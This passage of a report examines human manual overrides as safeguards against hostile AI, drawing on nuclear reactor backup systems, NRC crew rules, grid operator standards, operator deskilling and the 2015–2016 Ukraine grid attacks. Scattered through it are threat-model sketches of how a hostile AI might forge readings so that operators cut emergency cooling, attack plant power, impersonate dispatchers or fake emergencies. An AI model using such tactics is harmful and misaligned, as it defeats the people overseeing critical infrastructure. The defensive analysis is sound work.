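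An attacker can also choose when to make the software misbehave. NRC reviewers consider software that fails during an accident and software that starts equipment by mistake, but they assume the mistaken start doesn't coincide with another accident. They may also assume that dissimilar parts of the system work as designed. Both assumptions are reasonable for hidden bugs, the only source of common-cause failure that Branch Technical Position 7-19 covers. A capable attacker could start the wrong pump, block the reactor trip and alter the displays at the same time. The NRC warns that, even without an attacker, partly started emergency cooling combined with a false report of success may take an operator longer to sort out than a complete failure.

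Simple wiring removes many of these opportunities. Nobody can reprogram a relay over a network, although someone could still tamper with it in the factory or on site. In its review of a small Rolls-Royce reactor, ONR praised the hardwired protection system for considerably reducing the risk of a cyberattack causing an unacceptable release of radiation. The same reasoning would apply to an AI attacking the plant, as long as the operator's instruments were equally hard to tamper with.

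### How long designers wait for an operator

Designers avoid relying on people in the first minutes of an accident. Under a common convention, which the EPR follows, the safety analysis doesn't rely on any action in the control room until 30 minutes after the first clear warning, or on any action elsewhere in the plant until an hour after it. Operators may act sooner, but the plant has to stay safe if they don't.

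The NRC's Branch Technical Position 7-19 requires an applicant to show that operators can reach the controls under accident conditions and reliably complete the manual action in the time available. It sets no fixed number of minutes. If events move too fast for operators, the plant needs an automatic backup or some other defense. This is why the NCSS and the AP1000's backup both act automatically, even though they also support manual control.

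The half hour is a useful benchmark for anyone counting on human overrides against AI. Reactor operators train for years on a machine that engineers understand well, and alarms alert them when something is wrong, but designers still don't count on them to act immediately. A safeguard that relied on a power-plant worker to recognize an AI takeover and respond within five minutes would be much more demanding.

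### Three Mile Island: the wrong override

Operators who can override a machine can also override it when it is responding correctly. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. A control-room light showed only that an electrical signal had been sent to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

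Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes into the accident and began replacing the lost water. But the operators saw the water level rising in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, and concluded that there was too much water. Their training had stressed the danger of overfilling the tank, and within about five minutes of the accident's start they had cut back the emergency flow. Steam elsewhere in the system was actually pushing water up into the tank while the core was losing water. More than two hours passed before a supervisor who had just arrived suspected the relief valve and had a second valve closed behind it. By then the core was severely damaged, and about half of it eventually melted. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been fairly minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

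The manual controls and what little software there was worked as intended, but the operators misunderstood the plant's condition. An attacker who could forge a few readings might get trained operators to switch off the emergency cooling themselves, and the hardwired controls would carry out their commands. The NRC's requirement for diverse displays is therefore as important as its requirement for diverse controls.

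Human judgment has common-cause failures too. Operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor, made much the same mistake in 1977 as the operators at Three Mile Island later did, but their reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Adding people to a shift does little to prevent such mistakes if they have all had the same training. The supervisor who helped at Three Mile Island had an advantage over the operators, who had believed the wrong explanation for two hours.

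### Fukushima: manual control without power

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi exposed a different weakness, the control room's dependence on electricity. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off Japan's coast caused the three operating reactors to shut down automatically, as they should have. Diesel generators supplied electricity until a tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later. The water flooded most of the generators and switchboards and knocked out the batteries for Units 1 and 2. Their shared control room lost its lights and instruments. Workers later connected car batteries to restore some readings.

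At Unit 1, staff had to release steam and gas before pressure broke the containment, but the valves normally needed electricity and compressed air. On the morning of March 12, one team went into the reactor building and partly opened a valve by hand. A second team set out for another valve but turned back because of the radiation. Workers then opened a vent path with a portable air compressor. The pressure fell that afternoon, more than 14 hours after the plant manager had ordered preparations. A hydrogen explosion wrecked the upper part of the building about an hour later.

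Early on March 13, the operators at Unit 3 made things worse by manually stopping a steam-driven cooling pump. They intended to switch to a fire pump, which could push water in only at lower pressure, but they didn't have enough battery power to open the relief valves to reduce the pressure. The core went without cooling water for more than six hours.

These workers had authority, skill and great courage, but they lacked electricity and light, and they could not safely reach some of the equipment. Hardwired controls wouldn't have solved this. The UK EPR's NCSS needs electricity to run its circuits and to send commands to the switchgear. Both it and the Siemens-based system draw on alternating-current and battery-backed supplies in each division. Because the NCSS uses different technology, it is a backup against bad software, but a flood that takes out every supply would disable it too.

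A hostile AI could exploit the same weakness by attacking the electricity supply without touching the protection software. Operators who disconnect suspect software also need a manual fallback that can cool the reactor for days. A data center is easier to shut down safely because its servers stop when someone cuts the power, including any backup supply, and need no cooling afterward.

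## Required crews in reactor and grid control rooms

A manual control is useless unless someone is there to operate it. US law sets a minimum crew for a power reactor, but the rules for grid control rooms cover only who may work there and what they may do.

### The minimum crew for a US reactor

The crew rule was a response to the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC's interim criteria from 1980 required plants to keep a senior operator in the control room except during cold shutdown, when the reactor is off and cool. A binding rule followed in July 1983 and took effect at the start of 1984, according to the NRC's *Task HF1*. That rule is now section 50.54(m) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), which contains the country's nuclear rules.

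The rule counts two kinds of license holder. An operator may work the controls, and a senior operator may also direct others who do. The minimum on each shift depends on how many reactors are running and how many control rooms they have:

| Situation | Senior operators | Operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reactor, shut down | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One reactor, running | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two reactors running, one control room | 2 | 3 | 5 |
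| Two reactors running, two control rooms | 3 | 4 | 7 |

A senior operator has to be in the control room whenever a reactor is running. A licensed operator also has to be at the controls of every fueled reactor, even one that is shut down.

Keeping four people on duty around the clock takes 672 hours of work a week, or about 17 full-time jobs, not counting cover for vacation and training. The United States has about 95 power reactors, so fewer than 400 people on duty at any moment would satisfy the rule for the whole country. Cotra worries about coercion and defection at numbers in this range. But the crews work at dozens of sites, and each can stop only its own plant. The minimum also leaves out most of the workforce. According to NRC's *Issue 175*, it covers only licensed operators, and separate rules deal with fire brigades and emergency staff.

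### Earning and keeping a license

Part 55 of Title 10 governs licenses for operators at existing plants. Candidates usually train for more than a year in classrooms, on a simulator and in the plant. They must perform at least five significant control actions that change the reactor's power or the rate of its chain reaction, at the plant or on a simulator. They then take a written examination and an operating test, which includes handling faults on the simulator and explaining equipment around the plant.

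A license lasts six years and is valid only for the plant or plants it names. The holder must have a medical examination every two years. Requalification training runs in cycles of up to two years, with a written examination each cycle and an operating test every year. To stay on active status, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before taking charge of the controls again.

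These requirements make crews hard to replace at short notice, which gives them some leverage if they refuse to work. But a full crew is only a legal requirement. If half a crew walked out, the reactor would keep running until somebody or something shut it down, and an owner willing to break the law could leave it on. Owners can also prepare for a walkout by getting managers licensed to run the reactor. In 2012, Entergy locked out more than 200 union workers at its Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts and kept the reactor running with managers and other replacements.

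### NuScale's smaller crews

The crew table does not cover control rooms with more than two reactors. NuScale Power, an American company, wanted to run up to 12 small reactors from a single room. The NRC already had a method for considering exemption requests, which Persensky, Szabo and colleagues (2005) had prepared for its staff in *Guidance for Assessing Exemption Requests from the Nuclear Power Plant Licensed Operator*.

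Twelve separate plants with one reactor each would need 48 licensed people on shift. NuScale first proposed six for its twelve-reactor plant, three of them senior operators. It argued that its reactors needed much less attention in an emergency. The reactors sit in a shared pool of water and can cool themselves without pumps, and the safety analysis did not rely on operator action during the accidents the plant was designed to withstand.

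NuScale also tested crews in a control room simulator on demanding events that affected several reactors. Observers checked whether the crews completed the important tasks in time and measured their workload and how well they understood what was happening. The NRC accepted the six-person crew. In 2021 it accepted a further plan for only three people, two of them senior operators. That plan also dropped the shift technical advisor, an engineer whom plants added to each shift after the Three Mile Island accident.

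The cut is less drastic when measured by output. A conventional 1,000-megawatt reactor with a crew of four produces 250 megawatts per person. A 12-reactor NuScale plant of the original design would have produced about 600 megawatts with a crew of three, or 200 per person, though each person would have had four reactors to watch.

The trials were reasonable evidence that three people could handle the workload. But they involved only a few crews, and NuScale had no working plant to compare with its simulator. They also give little reason to think three people would notice if hostile software fed them plausible but false readings from 12 reactors at once.

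### Part 53: staffing by analysis

New plants now have the option that NuScale obtained as an exception. Part 53, a new set of licensing rules, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). Developers can still choose the older rules, but those who choose Part 53 propose their own crew and justify it with an analysis of the work.

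*Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* (eCFR, 2026), a federal regulation, requires a developer to list the plant's safety functions and assign each one to people, automation or the physical design. The NRC then approves a staffing plan, which the plant must follow until it has permanently closed and removed its fuel. Crews must also be able to get help from someone with engineering expertise, but that person doesn't have to be on shift.

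Part 53 divides plants into two classes. A "self-reliant-mitigation" plant can meet the safety criteria without human action to deal with an accident, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*. Every other plant is "interaction-dependent" and needs individually licensed operators and senior operators.

A self-reliant plant can use "generally licensed reactor operators" instead. Under eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* (2026), anyone whose job may involve working the controls of such a plant is licensed automatically, provided they follow the rules. The NRC doesn't approve each person in advance, but it can suspend a license for misconduct. The plant sends the NRC a list of names once a year, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule (2026).

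These operators still have to train and pass examinations. According to eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* (2026), the NRC approves the programs and may observe the examinations. But the plant runs the examinations, proposes how often operators must requalify, and can waive an examination if its approved program allows it. Operators who fail requalification are taken off duty until they have retrained and passed.

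Even a self-reliant plant must have an operator monitoring its reactors continuously, and only licensed people may manipulate the controls by hand. In an emergency, a senior or generally licensed operator must approve any departure from the plant's license conditions before it happens. The displays must show the actual position of relief valves, information the crew at Three Mile Island lacked.

Operators must also be able to shut down the reactor immediately "from their location", which need not be beside the reactor. The paragraph doesn't require the shutdown command to bypass the plant's software, either. An operator 500 miles away might therefore depend on a communications link that an attacker could cut or take over. The separate rules on manual controls could reduce this risk, but a reviewer would need to check the command's whole path from the operator to the reactor.

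Part 53 also allows *load following*, in which a plant automatically changes its output in response to outside signals, for example when demand on the grid falls. The older rules do not allow this, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026). Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026), an operator, an automated control system or an automatic protection system must be able to immediately refuse an unsafe demand. Any one of the three is enough, so the refusal no longer has to come from a person.

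A plan tailored to each plant is also harder to enforce than a headcount. An inspector can count four people in a room but needs expertise to judge whether two are enough. The NRC is losing some of its experts. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell complaining that the agency has lost its most senior and experienced staff and will replace them with interns and fellows.

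### Remote and autonomous reactors

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, ordering the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. One result is Part 57, which the agency proposed on May 1, 2026, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026). Microreactors are very small reactors that a factory might build in large numbers, some for remote sites.

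Part 57, as the NRC summarizes it, would go further than Part 53. Applicants could include equipment and programs for running a reactor remotely or autonomously, and the staffing rules would reflect operators' smaller role. One licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet, Power Magazine reports. The proposal would keep individual licenses for plants that depend on operators and general licenses for others. The NRC invited comments until June 15 and asked specifically about remote and autonomous operation, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*.

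A larger package followed in July. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes 17 measures affecting several parts of the regulations, including Part 50, which contains the 1983 crew table. The NRC's chairman said he hoped the commission would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In October, the agency finished one rule under the executive order, but it concerns reusing safety data from government reactor projects.

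As of December 2026, Part 53 is in force, while Part 57 and the July package appear to still be proposals. The crew table continues to apply to plants licensed under the older rules unless they have an exemption.

Crew rules, like the rules on manual controls, exist only to keep the reactor safe, so they weaken as designs improve. For anyone who wants people in power plants as a safeguard against AI, this trend matters more than the date of the next rule. A law meant to keep people there for that reason would need to state that purpose separately, or better engineering would gradually eliminate the jobs it was supposed to preserve.

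### Grid operators: certificates and authority, but no headcount

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. The standards require organizations that run the grid in real time to staff their operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. Operators earn the certificate by passing an exam and keep it through continuing education. Unlike the NRC's rules, the standards set no minimum number of people per shift.

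Grid reliability rules require a transmission operator, the organization responsible for part of the high-voltage network, to keep its area reliable, either by acting directly or by instructing others. Power plants and local utilities must follow these instructions unless doing so is physically impossible, unsafe or illegal, or would damage equipment. The people on shift must also have authority to approve planned outages of the equipment they use for monitoring and control, so they can refuse a badly timed software update.

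The organizations must also plan for losing their main control center. They must be able to transfer its functions to a backup within two hours and must test the arrangement every year, which includes running from the backup for at least two continuous hours. This protects well against a fire or an evacuation, but less well against hostile software if both centers run the same programs and constantly exchange data.

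Requiring operators to be certified and to have full authority to overrule the software would do little to stop a utility from cutting a shift from six people to one as the software improved. The remaining operator could meet both requirements but would have a great deal to watch and nobody nearby to ask whether a reading looked odd.

### AI in the grid control room

People still do much of the thinking in control rooms. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues worked with the grid operators RTE, in France, and TenneT, in the Netherlands and Germany, on *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (2025), which describes how engineers respond when a power line is close to overloading. The engineers look for a remedy themselves, such as rerouting electricity, changing what power stations produce or drawing on batteries, and test it in a simulation. They have few automated assistants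 to help them choose.

One proposed use of AI is an assistant that recommends remedies and learns from the engineers' responses. Mussi and colleagues warn that such systems must preserve human skills as well as human oversight. They define the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and a power station needs 12 minutes to change its output, the engineer has eight minutes to decide. An engineer who spends six of those minutes understanding the AI's recommendation has little time to work out an alternative, and may approve it just because doing nothing looks worse.

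Sharma and Pursiainen propose four modes of oversight that vary with the task. They would leave balancing that happens within milliseconds entirely to machines, require a person's approval before an AI reconfigures the grid or restores service, and have people set the goals and limits during a large failure or cyberwar. They also warn that constant alerts can overwhelm the operator. An AI that controlled the millisecond balancing could do a lot of damage before anyone could approve or refuse anything.

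The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply, which it classes as high-risk. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the Act doesn't prohibit full automation, but people must be able to oversee the system. Where relevant, the system must have built-in limits that it cannot override, and its overseers need competence, training and authority. These duties are not yet in force, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028.

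### How operators lose their skill

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, described the main weakness of these arrangements in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job that they understand and leave people with the rest. Operators must then watch the machine and take over when it fails. They are bad at watching because people cannot concentrate for long on a display where almost nothing happens, and they gradually get worse at taking over because they rarely do it.

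Taking over is also harder than doing the job continuously. An operator who has been controlling a process knows its recent history and can guess what it will do next. Someone who steps in during an emergency has to work this out under pressure. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. She added that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running them manually, but their successors would not have that experience. The most reliable automation might therefore require the most spending on training.

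Airline pilots provide some of the best evidence, because they use automation for most of a flight but must still be able to fly without it. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected captains and first officers fly a simulated landing approach by hand, with the usual guidance switched off. Some came from short-haul fleets, whose pilots land often, and others from long-haul fleets, whose pilots may land only a few times a month. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The researchers didn't assign pilots to the fleets at random, so other differences may have contributed, but the result fits Bainbridge's argument.

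In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand control and instrument checking were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognizing that an instrument had failed. A control room operator would need these skills most if hostile software falsified the readings. With only 16 pilots, the study can't give precise rates.

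The more recent *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the loss of skill can be quick. It compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after the centers began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent, even though the doctors were experienced and still did some examinations unaided. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

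### Practice without the automation

The usual reply is that operators should practice. Bainbridge herself suggested that they control the process by hand for a short time on each shift, or train on a good simulator if manual control would be too dangerous. Reactor crews already train on simulators as part of their requalification. The US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed.

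Simulators let crews rehearse disasters safely and repeatedly. But they can only reproduce faults that somebody has thought to program, as Bainbridge observed, and operators know they are in an exercise. Practicing on the real system tests the equipment and the staff together, and may reveal that a manual switch no longer works. It also carries some risk and usually reduces output. A utility could begin by having operators run a quiet part of the grid without the AI's advice for an hour, then try longer periods and busier days.

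The results from the 747 simulator suggest changing what crews rehearse. The most obvious drill is to switch off the automation and ask people to keep the service running. This is valuable, but it tells them from the start that something is wrong. Trainers could also leave the AI on and have it give plausible but bad advice, or falsify one set of readings without warning. They would then record how long the crew took to notice, what made them suspicious, and whether the most junior person felt able to speak up.

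## Restoring power by hand in Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

Hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine in December 2015 and again in December 2016, and both times utility workers restored it by hand. The attacks are rare real-world tests of whether people can run a grid after an enemy has taken over its control software.

Both attacks targeted *substations*, where a grid changes voltage and routes electricity between lines. Substations contain circuit breakers, switches that carry current when closed and stop it when open. Opening enough of them blacks out a district. Dispatchers normally watch and operate the breakers from a distant control room through a computer system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition).

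### December 2015: three companies lose their controls

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, workers at three regional distribution companies saw cursors moving on their screens as intruders shut down substations. The intruders had changed the passwords, so the staff could not log back in (Sobczak and Behr, *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, 2016). The hackers had entered the companies' office computers through infected email attachments more than six months earlier, then stolen passwords that let them into the control systems. US investigators who interviewed the companies' staff found that the three attacks came within 30 minutes of one another and affected about 225,000 customers (CISA, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, 2016). The US government later blamed Russian state hackers.

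The number of substations is less certain. One company, Kyivoblenergo, reported losing 30, which cut off 80,000 customers. But *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), the fullest technical account, gives a total of "at least 27" for all three companies. It was written by SANS, a cybersecurity training firm, and E-ISAC, which shares threat information among North American power companies. They suspected that 27 was too low, and Kyivoblenergo's own count suggests they were right.

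The hackers also tried to prevent a quick recovery. Robert Lee, who helped investigate the attack, told Insurance Journal (2016) that they "sort of blinded" the companies "in every way possible." They erased the software on many of the companies' computers and disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so even dispatchers with working computers couldn't close the breakers remotely. They flooded at least one company's telephone lines with thousands of calls, which kept customers from reporting outages. At about 6 p.m., one control center also lost its backup power.

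Staff then drove to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers themselves. Kyivoblenergo had restored power to all its customers by 6:56 p.m., less than three and a half hours after the outage began. The other companies needed up to six hours, according to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*. The weather was unusually mild for December, and hospitals in the region had generators, so the delay did less harm than it might have.

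It helped the crews that a distribution grid generally keeps delivering electricity without its computers until something changes the position of a switch. SANS's analyst had seen many utilities lose SCADA for a time without any customer losing power. The Ukrainian crews had to work quickly for a few hours, but once they had closed a breaker and the hackers could no longer reach it, electricity kept flowing even while the control room's screens stayed dark.

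### December 2016: a substation near Kyiv

Around midnight on December 17, 2016, the second attack hit one high-voltage substation, Pivnichna, which belonged to the national grid company, Ukrenergo. Parts of northern Kyiv and the surrounding region lost 200 megawatts of power, about a fifth of what the city uses at night, according to IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*.

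Ukrenergo's head, Vsevolod Kovalchuk, wrote that specialists switched the equipment to manual mode and began restoring the supply 30 minutes later. They finished within an hour and 15 minutes, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region* (2016) reported. Dark Reading's *Ukraine Investigates Possible Cyberattack In Kiev Blackout* (2016) mentioned a blackout of several hours, but *A new cyber-attack on the Ukrainian electrical network?*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, also gives the shorter time. Crews had one site to deal with instead of dozens, which probably explains most of the improvement on 2015.

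The 2016 attack was more ambitious. In 2015, hackers had opened the breakers themselves by operating the companies' control software remotely. In 2016, the hackers wrote the commands into their own software, which made the method easier to repeat at many sites. In *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid*, an analysis for the US Congress, Humphreys (2024) adds that Ukrainian operators closed the breakers without being able to see the whole system, which put equipment at risk.

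The hackers also tried to disable some *protective relays*, which detect dangerous faults, such as short circuits, and open a breaker before the current damages anything. They failed, partly because of programming errors, but the risk could have been much greater if they had succeeded. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, thinks the blackout may have been only the first stage of a plan to destroy equipment. According to SecurityWeek, Dragos researcher Joe Slowik concluded that the attackers also wanted wider outages.

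If the relays had stopped working, crews hurrying to restore power could have caused damage themselves by closing a breaker onto a faulty line with nothing to cut the current. A capable attacker can plan for a manual response, so crews need a way to check that the relays work before they switch anything on.

### What a crew needs

Someone restoring a substation by hand first has to know that it is off. Dispatchers who lose SCADA depend on reports from customers and field staff, so flooding the phone lines with calls can keep them from learning where the power is out. Dispatchers can also lose track of outages without a cyberattack. During the 2003 blackout in Italy, operators lost both SCADA and telecommunications and could not see the state of the network, according to CIGRE, an international association of power engineers. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's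 Electricity System* (2017) likewise warns that after some events utilities will have no overall view of the system to help them decide where to send crews.

The dispatcher also needs a network diagram that doesn't come from the compromised computers. A paper map will do if someone keeps it current. It should show which lines feed which districts and where people are working, because closing the wrong breaker can kill a repair worker.

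Next, a crew that knows the equipment has to reach the site. The crew needs a fueled vehicle and keys to the gate. According to E&E News, Suzanne Spaulding, a US homeland security official, credited the Ukrainian recovery to workers who "got in trucks and knew where to go".

At the substation, the crew disables remote control before closing any breakers, because the attacker might otherwise reopen them as soon as the crew leaves. Each breaker needs a local control that works without the compromised software. US nuclear regulators want manual controls to connect to equipment downstream of a software fault for the same reason. The Ukrainian substations still had Soviet-era manual controls.

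The crew then checks the equipment and contacts the dispatcher by telephone or radio. The dispatcher decides the order in which to close the breakers, so that crews at different substations don't reconnect too much demand at once or energize a line from an unexpected direction. Without that contact, even a good crew might restore its own substation and cause problems at the next one.

In both Ukrainian attacks, the rest of the grid was still running, so crews could reconnect the blacked-out districts to it. After a complete blackout, operators would have to start power stations without outside electricity, build up small separate networks and then join them. The networks' voltages and the timing of their alternating currents have to match closely before operators connect them. CIGRE reports that operators had trouble with this step in North America and Italy in 2003. Coordinating it by telephone,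 with no trustworthy measurements from the other end of the line, would be much harder than what the Ukrainian crews did.

The time needed to restore power also depends on the number of sites. If a company has ten crews and each needs two hours to reach and restore a substation, they could restore 30 substations in six hours. If the attacker switched off 300, the same crews would need 60 hours, even without sleeping. Batteries that power substation equipment and telephone towers might run out before then.

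Crews could also use these controls to disconnect a data center running a dangerous AI. They would open its breakers and keep the AI from closing them, the same way they keep hackers from reversing a repair. The site might still run on its own generators until they ran out of fuel or someone disabled them.

### Months without normal automation

The companies restored power before they had restored their control systems. CISA reported in an alert about two months after the 2015 attack that all three companies were still running under "constrained operations". Sobczak and Behr report that the hardest-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they couldn't trust their networks. After the 2016 attack, Ukrenergo also handed management of its automatic control systems to local staff while it investigated.

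Investigators have to find out how far an intruder got before anyone can safely reconnect the computers. Michael Assante, a director of SANS and a co-author of its report with E-ISAC, asked how a utility could be sure that no other malicious software remained hidden in its equipment. If a utility reconnected too early, the attacker might be able to attack again.

The main published accounts include no figures for extra wages or lost reliability during the manual period. By a rough calculation, keeping one person at each of Kyivoblenergo's 30 affected substations around the clock would take 5,040 hours of work a week, or 126 full-time jobs. Roving crews would cost less but respond more slowly. If a storm opened a breaker, the dispatcher would have to send a crew to close it, rather than closing it remotely in seconds as usual.

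A company would have to keep up this extra work for months while other staff investigated and rebuilt the computers. The 72-hour test proposed for chemical plants would cover only a small part of such a recovery.

The difficulty of manual operation also varies by industry. Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum producer, turned to manual operation after a ransomware attack in 2019, in which criminals locked its files and demanded payment. A factory has an advantage because its workers are already near the machines, while a grid company has to send people to scattered sites that normally have no staff. But a factory process may need constant attention, unlike a breaker once it is closed.

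In December 2025, hackers attacked wind, solar and heat plants in Poland. A large heating plant usually has operators on site, but most wind and solar farms run unattended. If an attacker disabled remote control at hundreds of small farms, technicians might need days or weeks to visit them all. Losing any one farm matters little to the grid, and operators could send technicians to the largest first, but in the meantime they would lack much of their usual information and control.

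### Could a more automated grid do the same?

SANS praised the Ukrainian staff but warned that more automated utilities might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand. Marty Edwards, who directed the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that a company with staff in one small region can keep some manual control more easily than one whose equipment is scattered across several states.

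Tom Fanning, the chief executive of the utility Southern Company, was more optimistic. He said the power industry could run manually because "we used to do it." This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the industry then employed people who ran it manually every day. Their successors may have had as little practice as Bainbridge feared, and some of the old controls will be gone.

Assante and two colleagues, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman, argued for putting people and non-programmable backup controls back into the most important parts of the grid. One of them remembered a worker called Fred who used to sleep at a substation and would change a setting when told to. Fred was a human chokepoint if nobody could change the setting without him, and he could also have asked why they wanted it changed.

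Others thought this was the wrong lesson. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, said that pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefense was "a step backward" and recommended better patches and safer code. Eric Spiegel, who ran Siemens' US business, said that a smarter grid would help prevent blackouts, though he accepted that it would give attackers more ways in. They have a point, because storms and worn-out equipment cause outages far more often than hackers do, and automation shortens those outages. But a utility can use remote control every day and still keep a local handle on the breaker, if it pays to maintain the handle and train people to use it.

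Ukraine still had manual controls mainly because its grid was old, not because anyone had installed them as a defense against hostile software. When a company replaces old equipment, it loses this kind of accidental safeguard unless someone notices it and includes it in the order for the new equipment.

Exercises could show whether an automated utility would cope, but many test easier conditions. Humphreys notes that American grid exercises often start with every system working, including communications, and treat the emergency as a single event. A January 2016 review of nine US utilities found that all of them had detailed plans for recovering from a blackout, and it recommended improvements. The reviewers left the loss of SCADA to a separate study, which the federal energy regulator published with NERC (FERC 2017). Written plans are useful, but they can't show whether a particular breaker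 will move or whether anyone on the night shift has ever moved it.

A better exercise would start with dead screens and jammed telephones and require crews to operate a sample of real breakers. Utilities could do this on lines already out of service for maintenance, which would limit the risk to customers.

### When the attacker keeps fighting

Hackers had compromised the Ukrainian utilities' control systems, but they could do little to stop crews from working at the substations. In 2015 the hackers couldn't block the roads or change what workers already knew about the substations. The hackers destroyed some communications equipment, but crews could close the breakers without replacing it. The attack then stopped, and although more malicious emails reached Ukrainian energy companies in January 2016, they caused no known outages.

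After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine had to keep restoring power as attacks continued. Ukrainian authorities stopped a cyberattack on nine substations that April. Later that year, the hacking group Sandworm probably opened breakers and caused another outage, according to *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023). Missiles and drones did far more damage. They hit 41 of the 94 crucial high-voltage substations in government-held territory, Humphreys reports, and the average household went without electricity for a total of five weeks between October 10 and the end of December 2022.

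Russian forces also struck sites Ukraine needed to restore power, including communications sites and factories that made replacement parts for its Soviet-era equipment. That old equipment had helped crews in 2015, but it was now a liability because few other companies still made parts for it. Ukraine had stockpiled spares and built reserve control facilities before the invasion, and it used Starlink satellite terminals when other communications failed. These preparations helped operators avoid a permanent collapse but could not keep the power on for everyone.

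Restoration also became much more dangerous. Michigan Public (2023) describes workers in flak jackets and helmets stringing new lines north of Lyman, in eastern Ukraine. Mine-clearing teams searched the ground about 100 yards ahead, and the workers stayed between plastic strips marking the searched area. By 2024 Russia was destroying equipment much faster than Ukraine could repair it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *With Russia targeting Ukraine's power grid, 'everyone is an electrician now'*. Semafor's *Ukraine's grid confronts the possibility of total collapse* reports that Kyiv and other cities had daily power cuts of 12 hours or more in late 2025. But operators were still choosing where to cut the supply to protect critical services, and the country had not had a total blackout since 2022.

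A hostile AI with no missiles could still interfere with the crews. It might imitate a dispatcher's voice and send them to the wrong substation, or cancel an order for spare parts. The 2015 hackers apparently didn't try this, but the January 2016 emails show how such deception could begin. They were made to look as if they came from Ukrenergo, and a Kyiv security specialist who read one called the imitation "perfect".

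CISA's alert advised companies to plan for a control system that is working against safe operation. A utility preparing for a hostile AI would have to be just as suspicious of its telephones, work orders and parts inventory. It could give crews code words to confirm instructions, keep printed lists of spare parts and have local supervisors whom the crews know by sight. These measures would slow the restoration, and the utility would need to account for the delay when deciding how many crews to employ.

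## Two-person rules and personnel screening for nuclear weapons

The US military assumes that anyone who works with nuclear weapons might be disloyal, unwell or mistaken, so it doesn't let anyone work on a weapon alone and keeps screening the people it has approved. Anyone who relies on people to stop an AI has to consider the same problem, because the AI may try to deceive those people or win them over.

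### What the second person is for

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013), the two-person concept is meant to keep anyone acting alone from tampering with or mishandling a weapon or one of its critical components. Units mark out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task.

Under a two-person rule for nuclear weapons, both people must have passed a reliability screening, finished safety training and learned the rules for the task, and each must be able to notice promptly if the other does something wrong. A guard who knows nothing about missiles couldn't act as the second person for a technician replacing a part, since the technician could do almost anything without the guard noticing a problem.

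Some of the equipment also requires two people. Launching a missile from a US silo takes two keys, which are too far apart for one person to turn at the same time, according to *Two-man rule* from The President and the Bomb. "Sigma 14" access covers information on how someone might defeat a weapon's safeguards, and the Department of Defense bars people who have it from two-person teams that could reach a weapon.

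Airmen may break the two-person rule when an emergency, not including war exercises, immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. The exception is sensible, but it gives an attacker a reason to fake an emergency.

### Who gets screened, and for what

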